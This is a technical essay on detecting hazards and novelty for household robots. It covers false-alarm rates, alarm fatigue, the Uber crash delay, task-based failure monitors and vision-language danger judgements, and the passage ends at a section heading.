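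One way to choose the threshold is conformal calibration, which uses the ranked scores of harmless calibration data to limit the false-alarm rate. The limit holds if the calibration and deployment data are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This assumption may fail in a home, which changes with the seasons and with what people buy. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) reports on a robot monitor that keeps learning after deployment. The monitor's false-alarm rate on successful runs stayed between 8 and 9% across the simulated test suites, but rose to between 19 and 37% under what the paper calls compound drift.

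The same paper notes that five calibration runs are too few to set a threshold for a 10% alarm rate. If a sixth run is exchangeable with those five, it has a one-in-six chance of scoring higher than all of them, so even a threshold set at the highest of the five scores would allow an alarm rate of about 17%.

### What happened in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers met these problems decades earlier, when they built software to detect break-ins from unusual activity. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) considered a small office network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records, so one record in 50,000 belonged to an intrusion.

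With perfect recall and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alarms would be real. Cutting recall to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that such a system is limited mainly by how well it suppresses false alarms, and less by how well it recognises intrusions. The anomaly detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high.

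Axelsson also noticed a flaw in a large evaluation run for DARPA, the US defence research agency. When the testers introduced new kinds of attack, recall fell sharply but false alarms did not rise. He suspected that this was because the harmless traffic in the test resembled the traffic in the training data, so the detectors were never tested on traffic that was new but harmless. Tests of household detectors have the same gap if they include no harmless new objects.

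Progress since then has been slow. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had false-alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions near 1 in 1,000. The kitchen detector needs a rate of about 1 in 16,000 for half of its alarms to be real. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists ignoring the base rate among the field's common mistakes. It gives the example of a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, which produces 100 false alarms for every 99 real ones when there is one attack per 100 harmless events. Hazards in the kitchen are much rarer, at one per 14,399 harmless checks.

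In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators rarely used anomaly detectors despite extensive research. Part of their answer was that ordinary network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities occur all the time. They also described a "semantic gap" between reporting that activity differs from the past and telling the operator whether it is an attack. Lowering the statistical error doesn't close that gap, because a correct report of unusual activity can still describe something harmless.

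Sommer and Paxson recommended that builders define the threat narrowly and study what the detector's alarms mean in practice. Studying the alarms would also help in a home, but defining the threat narrowly is much harder when nobody has named the hazard.

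## Deciding who or what responds to an alarm

The cost of a false alarm depends on what the robot does next. Slowing down for a minute wastes a few seconds, while phoning the owner at work may interrupt a meeting. The builder can choose among several responses:

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | Delay | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | A few seconds | Almost none | The robot still reaches the hazard |
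| Take another route | Up to a minute | Almost none | There is no other route, or it is worse |
| Stop | An unfinished chore | Almost none | A pan left on the heat keeps getting hotter |
| Ask the resident | An interruption | Seconds to hours | Nobody is home, awake or willing to answer |
| Call a remote operator | Paid time and some privacy | Seconds to minutes | The operator is busy or the connection drops |
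| Log for later | A few seconds of review | Hours or days | The harm happens first |

The robot can slow down, reroute or stop immediately, because these responses don't need a person's attention. But they only change what the robot does, so they can't put out a fire that it didn't start. A robot that stops too often is also useless.

### Why one threshold can't serve every response

Elkan's cost rule gives each response its own threshold. If *p* is the chance that a hazard is present, *L* the harm if nobody deals with it, *s* the share of that harm the response prevents, and *c* the cost of responding, the robot should respond when:

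`p > c / (s × L)`

Suppose an unnamed hazard in the kitchen does as much harm as losing 10,000 minutes, or about a week. The minutes lost and shares below are invented. The last two columns are calculated for the kitchen detector with an AUROC of 0.972, assuming one hazard in 14,400 checks and scores that follow a bell curve. Each row is calculated as if its response were the only one available.

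| Response | Cost in minutes | Harm prevented | Worthwhile if the chance of a hazard exceeds | Share of hazards that trigger it | Needless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down for a minute | 0.2 | 10% | 1 in 5,000 | 83% | 20 a day |
| Stop and leave the chore | 10 | 50% | 1 in 500 | 54% | 2.3 a day |
| Phone the resident at work | 40 | 80% | 1 in 200 | 41% | 0.8 a day |
| Wake the resident at night | 200 | 80% | 1 in 40 | 20% | 1 in 10 days |

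If the builder used one threshold for every response, setting it low enough for slowing down would make the robot phone the resident 20 times a day. Setting it high enough to justify waking someone would make the robot pass 80% of hazards without slowing down.

With several thresholds, the robot could slow down when the score passed the lowest, and go around the object if there was room. Above the second threshold it would stop, after first finishing any step that is dangerous to interrupt, such as putting down a kettle. Above the third it would send the resident a picture and a question, then call a remote operator if nobody replied within two minutes. It would log every episode. A spoken question to someone already in the kitchen is much less disruptive than a phone call, so the robot could ask it at a lower score.

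A robot that based its response on novelty alone might wake the resident for a birthday balloon but not slow down for a tea towel on a lit hob.

In *See Something, Say Something*, Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026) instead graded a patrol robot's responses by estimated risk. A language model rates each detected hazard from 0 to 10. At 4 or below, the robot speaks calmly to people nearby and sounds no alarm. From 5 to 7, it sounds an alarm and messages a remote responder. At 8 or above, it alerts a coordination system as well. A knife gets a low rating in a kitchen and a high one in a corridor.

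The team ran the robot more than 60 times in corridors and a kitchen. Detection accuracy was 80%, compared with 70% for a version that gave each kind of object a fixed risk level. Even with 60 runs of each version, a difference that size could easily be due to chance. The team's objective function includes a penalty for alarm fatigue, but they did not measure whether people kept responding to alarms over time.

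Their robot took about 12 seconds on average to deliver a message, mostly because it was waiting for models running in the cloud. A robot arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels 3 metres in that time, so a home robot should slow down before it asks what to do.

### How many robots one operator can help

A remote operator can respond when the resident is out, but the builder has to work out how many robots each operator can serve. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates this for robots learning to handle objects, based on the time one person spent helping a single robot. Ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of an operator's time, depending on the task. The paper notes that such averages don't establish the maximum number of alerts that could arrive together or the longest a robot could wait.

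At two minutes each, the original kitchen detector's 24 false alarms a day would take up 10% of an operator's time. If alarms arrive at random and the operator is busy for a share *ρ* of the day, queueing theory gives the average wait for these two-minute calls as:

`wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) minutes`

With five robots, *ρ* is 0.5 and the average wait is one minute. With nine robots, the average wait is nine minutes, and with ten the queue keeps growing. A company that planned only for the average workload might assign nine robots to each operator and find that help usually came too late.

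People can handle some overlapping requests. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) tested remote operators who guided automated vehicles past road works, and found that they could manage several requests at once, within limits. They were more satisfied with two simultaneous requests than with one. But they were alert and rested, so the results don't show how they would do at the end of a shift.

An operator who waits for alarms also sees only what the detector flags. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) concludes that remote supervisors need to be able to step in on their own initiative as well as receive requests for help. *Attune* (2026) describes existing robot services in which some operators watch continuously and others respond only to alerts. An operator who watches continuously could notice the towel on the hob, but this would take far more of their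 time.

*Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) cites a 2023 survey by the security company Vectra AI, in which computer security monitoring teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and could not deal with 67% of them. There seems to be no comparable evidence on how robot operators respond after months of needless help requests.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

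Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond to alarms more slowly, or stop responding, after many alarms that did not matter. Much of the evidence comes from intensive care. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. They counted 2,558,760 alarms, of which 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed.

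Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient accounted for 45% of these alarms, so the percentage might be quite different in another month. Many of the true alarms did not matter either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 alarms for a fast rhythm called ventricular tachycardia were true. Only 12 of those episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend treatment. The other 156 resemble a novelty detector's alarm for a balloon, because the monitor identified the rhythm correctly but nobody needed to act.

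Drew and colleagues counted alarms and judged their accuracy, but did not measure how nurses responded. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, a systematic review, reports that intensive-care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms, and that the overload may lead them to respond late to some alarms or ignore them. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not established exactly how fatigue relates to the number of alarms and do not agree on how to measure fatigue.

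*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If fatigue simply built up with exposure, the nurses who worked more days should have reported more of it. But a survey this small could miss a moderate difference, and it relied on self-reports.

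### Answering alarms in proportion to their accuracy

In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 students during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were real. The other 10% or so answered nearly all or nearly none.

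Matching is a poor policy for someone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. If answering one alarm is worthwhile, answering all of them is, because each has the same chance of being real. A person who answers a random quarter of them misses three-quarters of the emergencies. In the kitchen, where one alarm in 800 is real, a resident who matched that rate would answer about one alarm every 33 days. This estimate extrapolates far below the 25% that Bliss and colleagues tested, but it shows that the detector might provide little protection even if it caught 90% of hazards.

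People can do better if they have a way to check an alarm. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined results from 22 studies in which people used an alarm system while doing another task. For every 10-point rise in precision, people followed alarms without checking about 7 points more often and checked them about 5 points less often. Below a precision of roughly 70%, people checked alarms more often than they followed them without checking. The 70% is approximate because the checking results for alarms come from only three studies, but almost any household novelty detector would be far below it. The robot should therefore send a clear picture with each alarm so that people can check it.

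Schuler compares this figure with an earlier review by Wickens and Dixon (2007), which found that an aid does more good than harm only when it is right more than about 70% of the time. That percentage differs from precision because it covers all of the aid's judgements, including those where it raises no alarm. The original kitchen detector is right on about 95% of checks, although only 0.12% of its alarms are real. A detector that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99% of checks. The 70% rule comes from experiments in which the thing to detect was common, so it isn't a sound basis for approving a detector of rare hazards.

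### Trusting alarms and trusting silence

False alarms and misses can have different effects on people. Compliance means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance means leaving things alone when it is silent. One theory held that false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students track a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. Some students had no aid, and others had an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The aid prone to false alarms caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms.

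| Aid | Alarms and misses | Seconds to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | No alarms | 0.91 |
| Perfect | 40 true alarms | 0.41 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 true alarms, 32 false | 1.69 |
| Prone to misses | 8 true alarms, 32 misses | 0.37 |

The response times for the three aids cover only the failures that triggered an alarm. Students whose aid raised false alarms took about four times as long to respond as those with a perfect aid, and longer than those with no aid. They also tracked the target less well while the aid was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge, which was unnecessary because their aid never missed a failure. The false alarms had reduced both their compliance with alarms and their reliance on the aid's silence.

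These results don't support a simple cry-wolf effect, in which people stop answering after enough false alarms. The same students still responded to 93% of the true alarms and went along with only 35% of the false ones. They were slower because they checked first. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports a cockpit experiment in which an alert with four false alarms for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on another task. But in Dixon and colleagues' experiment, 56% of the alarms were real and the students were paid to stay attentive. In a household, a far smaller share of the alarms would be real, and people would have to deal with them for months while doing other things.

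Reduced reliance can even be useful in a home. When the aid was prone to misses, the students caught about 95% of the failures it missed, because they kept watching the gauge. A novelty detector that overlooks familiar hazards is also prone to misses, so residents should keep checking the hob themselves, though they may stop if the robot stays quiet.

### When households remove the alarm

Unlike nurses, residents can remove an alarm that annoys them. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* followed a large rollout of smoke alarms in Cape Town. Nuisance alarms became more frequent over time, and people became desensitised to them. Many households removed their alarms, although some alarms came down during building work and never went back up. Cooking, especially frying meat, was a common trigger, and the problem was worst in small homes without a partition between the stove and the bed.

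*Changes in smoke alarm coverage following two fire department home visiting programs* reports how often homes in another setting lost full smoke alarm coverage, but not why. After a fire department visit, 612 homes in the study had working alarms on every level. Six months later, 117 of them (19%) did not. Some residents may have disabled nuisance alarms, but faulty devices or building work could also have contributed.

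A home robot's builder should let residents mute novelty alarms without switching off anything else. If residents could silence these alarms only by disabling all of the robot's safety software, a household tired of alarms about balloons would also lose the shield that keeps the robot from holding a knife near a child.

### The one-second delay in the Uber crash

Designers can also limit needless reactions to false alarms by making the software wait before it acts. On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software was designed to wait one second after it detected an emergency. Uber said it added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

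The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian. It switched between labelling her "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", which meant an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement at each change. The software treated unknown objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path, so the car was less cautious when it failed to recognise something.

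The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and began its one-second wait without alerting the human operator. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

The crash shows that a delay meant to filter out false alarms also takes time when the alarm is real. The operator was supposed to take over during the one-second delay, but the software didn't signal that the delay had begun. The crash doesn't show that the delay caused the death, or that removing it would have prevented the collision. When the delay began, the woman was about 22 metres away, and the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop under the hardest braking the software allowed. Braking could still have reduced the force of the impact, but the software was not allowed to brake hard for that purpose alone.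 Without the delay, it would have sounded the alert and begun to slow the car gently one second earlier.

The NTSB identified several other failures. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up only about a second before impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking. In simulations by Volvo, the car's manufacturer, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be reasonable during development, when false alarms are expected, but found that Uber had too few backups.

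Uber later phased out the delay and reported no increase in hard braking from false detections. But it had also improved how the software tracked and classified objects, so the original system may still have needed the delay.

A home robot that waits for several flagged frames before raising an alarm has the same kind of delay. The builder can make this delay safer by having the robot slow down at the first flagged frame and wait for confirmation only before it stops or calls someone.

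### What to log in a trial

None of these studies can predict how one household will respond to one robot, so the builder has to measure it. A trial should log at least five things:

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Alarms per day | Alarm episodes in each home, separately for each response |
| Share answered | Episodes in which someone looks at the picture or the place within a set time, such as two minutes |
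| Response time | The median, with unanswered alarms counted as longer than the limit |
| Alarms switched off | Homes and hours in which someone muted, covered or unplugged the alarm |
| Hazards missed after an ignored alarm | Hazards that the detector flagged and nobody dealt with in time |

The trial should record whether the resident opened the picture, because pressing "continue" without looking silences an alarm but doesn't check it. It should also record how often residents inspect the kitchen when the robot is silent. If they inspect it less over time, they may be relying on the detector to catch hazards that it can't.

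To check for alarm fatigue, the tester can compare the share of alarms residents answer in the first week with the share in later weeks. If each home has only about one real hazard a month, there will be too few for this comparison. The tester could add one safe imitation per home each month, such as a dummy swollen battery, without making real alarms much more common. If the detector flagged 30 of these imitations across all the homes and residents answered 24, the 95% confidence interval for the true share answered would be about 61% to 92%.

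Homes that switch the alarm off should stay in the results, with any later hazards counted as unanswered. If the tester drops these homes, the share of hazards answered will seem to rise as the most annoyed households leave the trial.

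## Filtering out novelty that does not affect the task

A detector that ignored harmless novelty would raise fewer needless alarms. Researchers mainly try to achieve this by having a robot react to something new only when it makes the robot worse at its task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that works as well as ever around a new lamp would not raise an alarm about it. This approach requires a measure of how much a new thing affects the task, and the usual measures are available only after the robot has acted.

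### Novelty and regret

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, separate novelty in the world from novelty in a robot's observations and novelty in its internal state. Something is a world novelty if it differs by more than a threshold *δ* from everything the robot has encountered so far, a record they call *E*:

`min over w in E of D(w, w_new) > δ`

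*D* is a measure of difference that depends on the task. An observation novelty passes the same test when *D* compares sensor readings. An agent novelty is anything that the robot's software classifies as new or can't match to a state it knows.

Novelty can occur in the world, in the sensor data or in the robot's classification without occurring in all three. A plate that is dangerously hot for the first time is a world novelty, but a colour camera shows nothing new, so Boult and colleagues would call it imperceptible. If a classifier labels a visibly swollen battery as a kettle, the battery is an ignored novelty. A glitch that garbles the picture of an unchanged kitchen is a faux novelty.

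To measure how much a novelty matters, they use regret, which compares the loss from the robot's action with the loss from the best available action:

`regret = loss(action taken) − loss(best action)`

They demonstrate this with a simulated cart, which a controller pushes left or right to balance a pole. The loss is 1 if the pole tips too far or the cart leaves its track. They changed the physics without giving the controller any information about the change. The controller balanced the pole as well as before over a wide range of gravity values, so it could safely ignore that change. It performed worse under a constant sideways force.

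In their terms, a world novelty that causes little regret is "managed", while a "nuisance novelty" is one for which two measures of regret disagree strongly. World regret compares the robot's action with the best action given all the facts, while observation regret compares it with the best action given only the sensor data. By this definition, a battery that is damaged inside but looks normal is a nuisance novelty if the robot starts a fire by wiping over it. World regret is high because anyone who knew about the damage would have left the battery alone. Observation regret is near zero because the best possible controller with the same camera image would also have wiped over it.

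Later papers use "nuisance novelty" to mean novelty that is irrelevant to the task. Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022), in *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, cite the original definition, but their example is a dancer wearing a shirt of a colour the software has never seen. Goel, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *NovelGym*, apply the term to novelty that affects neither an agent's task nor its representation of the world. A builder who filtered out nuisance novelty as Boult and colleagues define it could filter out the damaged battery. The novelty a household wants to filter out is closer to managed novelty, provided that the loss includes harm.

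That condition is hard to meet. If the loss counts only the crumbs left on the worktop, a balloon and a swollen battery both cause zero regret. In NovelGym, where a simulated agent gathers materials to make a pogo stick, a fire on the crafting table counts as detrimental because the agent can't use the table until it puts the fire out. By that definition, a fire that left the table usable would not be detrimental. Boult and colleagues warn against deciding in advance what matters to a task, because new situations can affect it unpredictably. They add that nobody can know the risk of an unknown item until it becomes known, so regret can only be scored afterwards.

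### Raising an alarm when costs rise

*Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2021) presents a detector based on how well the robot performs its task. The designer first defines a cost between 0 and 1 for each attempt at the task. In the grasping test, the cost was 0 if the robot lifted a mug by 10 centimetres without its palm touching the mug, and 1 otherwise.

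The robot then trains in *m* example environments. A theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, which concerns how well learned behaviour carries over to new cases, converts the average training cost into a limit on the expected cost in further environments of the same sort:

`expected cost ≤ average training cost + √R`

*R* shrinks as *m* grows and is larger the further training moved the controller from its starting point. The limit holds with probability at least 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is now a small probability that the designer chooses.

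After *n* attempts in a new setting, the detector raises an alarm if their average cost exceeds the limit by more than a margin for bad luck:

`average new cost > limit + √( ln(1/δ′) / 2n )`

If the new setting is no harder than the old one, the probability of an alarm is at most *δ* + *δ′*. Setting *δ* to 0.01 and *δ′* to 0.04 therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%. The limit for grasping mugs was 0.1. With these settings, the failure rate over ten attempts must exceed 0.50 to raise an alarm, so at least six grasps must fail. Over 100 attempts, 23 failures are enough. If every grasp fails, the detector can raise an alarm after two.

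A matching test can indicate that the new setting is no harder. If neither test is conclusive, the detector returns "unknown". Farid and colleagues also limit the false-negative rate, but they count a false negative only when the detector labels a harder setting as no harder. An "unknown" doesn't count as an error, so a detector that always returned "unknown" would satisfy both limits. A false-negative rate below 5% therefore doesn't imply a recall above 95%.

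The team trained the grasping controller on 500 simulated mugs and tested it on a real robot arm. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the detector raised an alarm after three attempts. It also raised an alarm when they varied the mugs' positions over a half-metre range, but not over smaller ranges.

Their other robot was a drone that had to avoid obstacles, with a cost that rose as it got closer to one. In simulation, they tested it on layouts of four randomly placed obstacles that were new to the drone but about as difficult as those in training. A score based on the controller's highest output probability, like the confidence scores for image classifiers, flagged every group of ten flights. A similar score based on logits flagged 98.6% of the groups, while the cost-based detector flagged 0.1%. This is strong evidence that the method can filter out novelty that doesn't affect the task.

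On the real drone, the detector also raised an alarm about wind from a fan, which the controller's depth images could not show. Costs can therefore reveal a problem that the robot's camera cannot detect. But the detector raised no alarm after ten flights through narrower gaps, which the team had meant to be harder. The evidence reached 0.81, below the 0.95 required for an alarm.

The detector can respond to costs only after the robot has incurred them. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using predicted costs instead. A household might accept a few failed grasps before an alarm, but not a few fires. Averaging makes the problem worse when disasters are rare. Suppose a chore has a cost of 1 if it starts a fire and 0 otherwise, and the limit from training is zero, which is lower than any real training could achieve. With *δ′* still at 0.04, the detector would raise an alarm over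 300 chores only if at least 22 of them started fires.

The cost function has the same gap as the safety specification, because someone has to think of a harm before they can assign it a cost. In the grasping test, lifting a mug has a cost of 0 even if boiling water spills onto somebody's hand.

### Monitors that watch for failure

Newer monitors try to detect a failure during a single attempt. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes one called Sentinel, which first checks whether a robot's plans are consistent. The controller might plan 16 movements, carry out eight and then plan another 16, so each new plan overlaps the previous one by eight movements. Sentinel measures the statistical distance *D* between the two sets of plans for the shared movements and adds up the distances during the attempt:

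`score = Σ D(previous plan, new plan)`

A robot that keeps switching between going left and right around an obstacle soon builds up a high score. The threshold is set so that about 5% of successful runs in familiar conditions exceed it. Alongside this check, a VLM assesses from video whether the robot is making progress.

Agia compared the consistency score with three novelty scores based on feature distances. Two simulated robots had to close boxes whose sizes were outside the range of the training data, and they succeeded in 41% of the runs. All three novelty scores flagged every successful run, while the consistency score flagged 7% of the successes and 99% of the failures. In another simulated task, pushing a T-shaped block, a novelty score did well because unfamiliar states tended to lead to failure.

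Checking consistency doesn't help when a robot confidently does the wrong thing. In tests dominated by steady failures, such as stalling, the consistency check caught only 44% of failures, and adding the VLM raised this to 93%. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) also combines a consistency score with a second signal, a Mahalanobis distance on the controller's features. It argues that novelty alone is insufficient because an unfamiliar state need not lead to failure, and a controller can fail with nothing unusual in view.

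Other monitors learn from examples of failure, as Mahato and Ren's classifier did. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) trains a classifier on a VLA's internal activations during successful and failed attempts. FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) instead learns only from successful attempts and scores how unusual a new attempt looks.

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, compared both with a monitor of their own. It reads from the VLA's activations how much of the task seems to remain, then subtracts the share that should remain at time *t*:

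`score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / usual duration)`

If wiping the worktop usually takes 40 seconds, a quarter of the task should remain after 30 seconds. If the probe estimates that 70% remains, the score is the difference, 0.45, which means the robot is well behind. The probe learns only from successful attempts.

The table gives each monitor's AUROC for separating moments after a failure from other moments. "New tasks" are tasks that the researchers left out of the monitor's training. The image-novelty score comes from another monitor, FIPER.

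| Monitor | Trained on failures? | Simulation, all tasks in training | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image novelty (FIPER) | no | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Activation novelty (FAIL-Detect) | no | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| SAFE, simple network | yes | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| SAFE, network with memory | yes | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Progress probe | no | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

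On tasks included in training, the novelty scores did about as well as the monitors trained on failures. On new tasks in simulation, they fell close to chance while SAFE continued to perform well. On the real robot, the order reversed, and FAIL-Detect did better than both versions of SAFE. But that test had only 20 attempts per task, and results for individual tasks were erratic. On pouring coffee beans, the progress probe had an AUROC of 0.26 when its training included that task and 0.84 when it didn't.

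Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a monitor on attempts labelled only as successes or failures, so it had to learn which moments indicated failure. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures flagged and the share of successes not flagged. With OpenVLA in simulation, their monitor scored 85% on familiar tasks and 83% on new ones, while a monitor based on Mahalanobis distance fell from 67% to 51%. They also gave their novelty baselines examples of failures, so these were not pure novelty scores. On new kitchen tasks with a real robot, their monitor reached 97%, compared with 84% for FAIL-Detect's score and 88% and 60% for the two versions of SAFE.

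Training on failures therefore seems to help overall, although a novelty score sometimes outperforms a classifier trained on them. Both approaches still have trouble detecting failures early. When Bhardwaj and colleagues set the progress probe's threshold so that 5% of successful attempts triggered an alarm, the probe had detected 19% of failures by the halfway point and 64% by the end.

### Finishing the task while causing harm

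All these monitors look for task failure, which is different from harm. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) dates a failure from the moment the robot makes an obvious mistake or stalls badly enough to require intervention. *FailureSpot* (2026) labels a moment as a failure when the robot is no longer making meaningful progress. A robot that crushes a battery while successfully cleaning a worktop is still making progress on its task, so this definition would not count the crushing as a failure.

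*SafeStage* (2026) measures the unsafe success rate, the share of attempts in which the robot reaches its goal but violates a safety condition. Unsafe successes can be common. In one task from *ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), two language models planning for a robot both succeeded in every attempt, but one did so safely 73% of the time and the other never did.

Failure and harm are still related. *SafeManip* (2026) checked robots in simulation against a set of safety properties. On one collection of tasks, the robots violated at least one property in 29 to 42% of attempts. In any given safety-relevant situation, a violation was roughly 1.7 to 7 times as likely in a failed attempt as in a successful one, so a failure monitor would catch some harm.

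A failure monitor could also miss most of the harm, because robots that usually succeed meet most dangerous situations during successful attempts. Suppose 80 of 100 dangerous situations occur in successful attempts, each with a 2% risk of a violation, and the other 20 occur in failed attempts, each with a 6% risk. That gives 1.6 expected violations during successes and 1.2 during failures, so a monitor that detected every failure and nothing else would miss 57% of the violations. The 2% and the threefold difference are within the ranges that SafeManip reports. These benchmarks also count only violations of conditions that someone wrote down, so the share of harm that a failure monitor misses could be higher.

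*Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) argues that the robot should still meet its safety requirements when a task fails, which may mean it can't simply stop if it is already moving or holding something.

### Training with a few known anomalies

Another way to make a detector more selective is to show it some examples of what it should flag. Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, did this with the density model Real NVP. Besides the usual training on normal frames, they added a penalty that compares the score *s* of a normal frame with that of a known anomaly:

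`penalty = max(0, 100 + s(normal) − s(anomaly))`

If the normal frame scores 120 and the anomaly scores 150, the penalty is 70. The penalty is zero when the anomaly scores at least 100 points higher than the normal frame.

This experiment produced the rise in AUROC from 0.73 to 0.80 that Mantegazza's thesis also reports. Training with 64 anomalous frames raised the AUROC to 0.75, and there was little improvement beyond about 1,000 frames. An ordinary classifier needed far more data. With fewer than 64 anomalous frames, it did worse than the density model did with none. Detection of kinds of anomaly left out of training improved only slightly, and only when training included more than six other kinds.

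This version also does not filter out harmless novelty. The researchers labelled all anomalies alike, so the penalty raises the scores not only of puddles but also of hanging cellophane, which they call harmless. A builder could probably reduce alarms about balloons and lamps by treating them as normal in the penalty and keeping only hazards as anomalies. But a detector that learns to ignore shiny, inflated foil balloons might also learn to ignore a swollen battery in a foil pouch.

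### Letting the robot get used to a home

The robot can also add new observations to its reference set as it works, so that a new lamp raises an alarm only on its first day. Under Boult and colleagues' definition, the lamp is no longer new once it is in the record *E*, because its distance from the nearest earlier experience is then close to zero. Prijatelj and colleagues take a similar approach to recognising human activities in video. Their software groups unfamiliar activities into provisional classes, sends some of them to people for labelling, and treats the classes as known from then on.

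Updating the reference set filters out hazards just as effectively as harmless novelty. If the robot flags a swollen battery, nobody responds, and the robot adds that day's images to the set overnight, the battery can look familiar by morning.

A gradual change might never raise an alarm if the reference set is updated regularly. Suppose a battery swells so slowly that its image moves 0.2 units a day through feature space, and the detector raises an alarm when an image is more than 5 units from the nearest reference image. With a fixed reference set, this happens on day 26. If each day's image is added to the set, the nearest reference image is always yesterday's, 0.2 units away, so the battery could swell until it bursts without raising an alarm.

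The builder could keep the original reference set and compare each observation with both versions. This would catch the slow swelling, but it would also raise an alarm about a growing houseplant. The robot could also wait to add an object until someone confirms that it is harmless, even if an alarm goes unanswered. It would then ask again after a few months. This takes more of the household's time, though, and a resident who doesn't recognise a swollen battery may confirm it as harmless. Nobody seems to have measured how often updating the reference set hides a hazard in real homes.

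### Looking for signs of damage

Immunologists have faced a similar problem, because the body tolerates many foreign things, including food. In *Tolerance, Danger, and the Extended Family* (1994), Polly Matzinger proposed the danger model, which holds that the immune system responds mainly to signs of damage, such as substances that injured cells release, and that foreignness alone is not enough. *Introducing Dendritic Cells as a Novel Immune-Inspired Algorithm for Anomaly Detection* (Greensmith, Aickelin and Cayzer, 2005) adapts this idea into an algorithm that looks for data that tend to appear together with danger signals.

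A home robot could similarly raise an alarm only when something new coincides with a sign of damage, such as smoke, unusual heat, breaking glass or a cry of pain. In a kitchen with 300 harmless new things and one hazard a month, where half of all hazards look new, the perfect novelty detector would raise 300 false alarms a month and catch 50% of hazards. If 1% of the harmless new things happen to coincide with a sign of damage, the added condition cuts false alarms to 3 a month. If half of the hazards that look new show such a sign early enough to help, the share of alarms that are real rises from about one in 600 to one in 13, but recall falls from 50% to 25%.

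If the builder applied this rule strictly, the robot would ignore smoke from a burning tea towel, because the towel and the hob are familiar. Smoke should trigger an alarm by itself, as it does in a smoke detector. Someone also has to choose the signs of damage in advance, and some hazards give none until a person is hurt. For example, bleach in a lemonade bottle produces no smoke, heat or noise before somebody drinks it.

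## Adding a vision-language model's judgement of danger

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Its training data include many descriptions of fires, poisonings and faulty batteries, so a builder can give it a picture of the kitchen and ask what could hurt someone, without first listing which signs of damage to look for. But running a VLM is slower than computing a novelty score, and VLMs also raise false alarms, so the builder has to decide when to query one and how much to rely on its answer.

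### Which scenes the model sees

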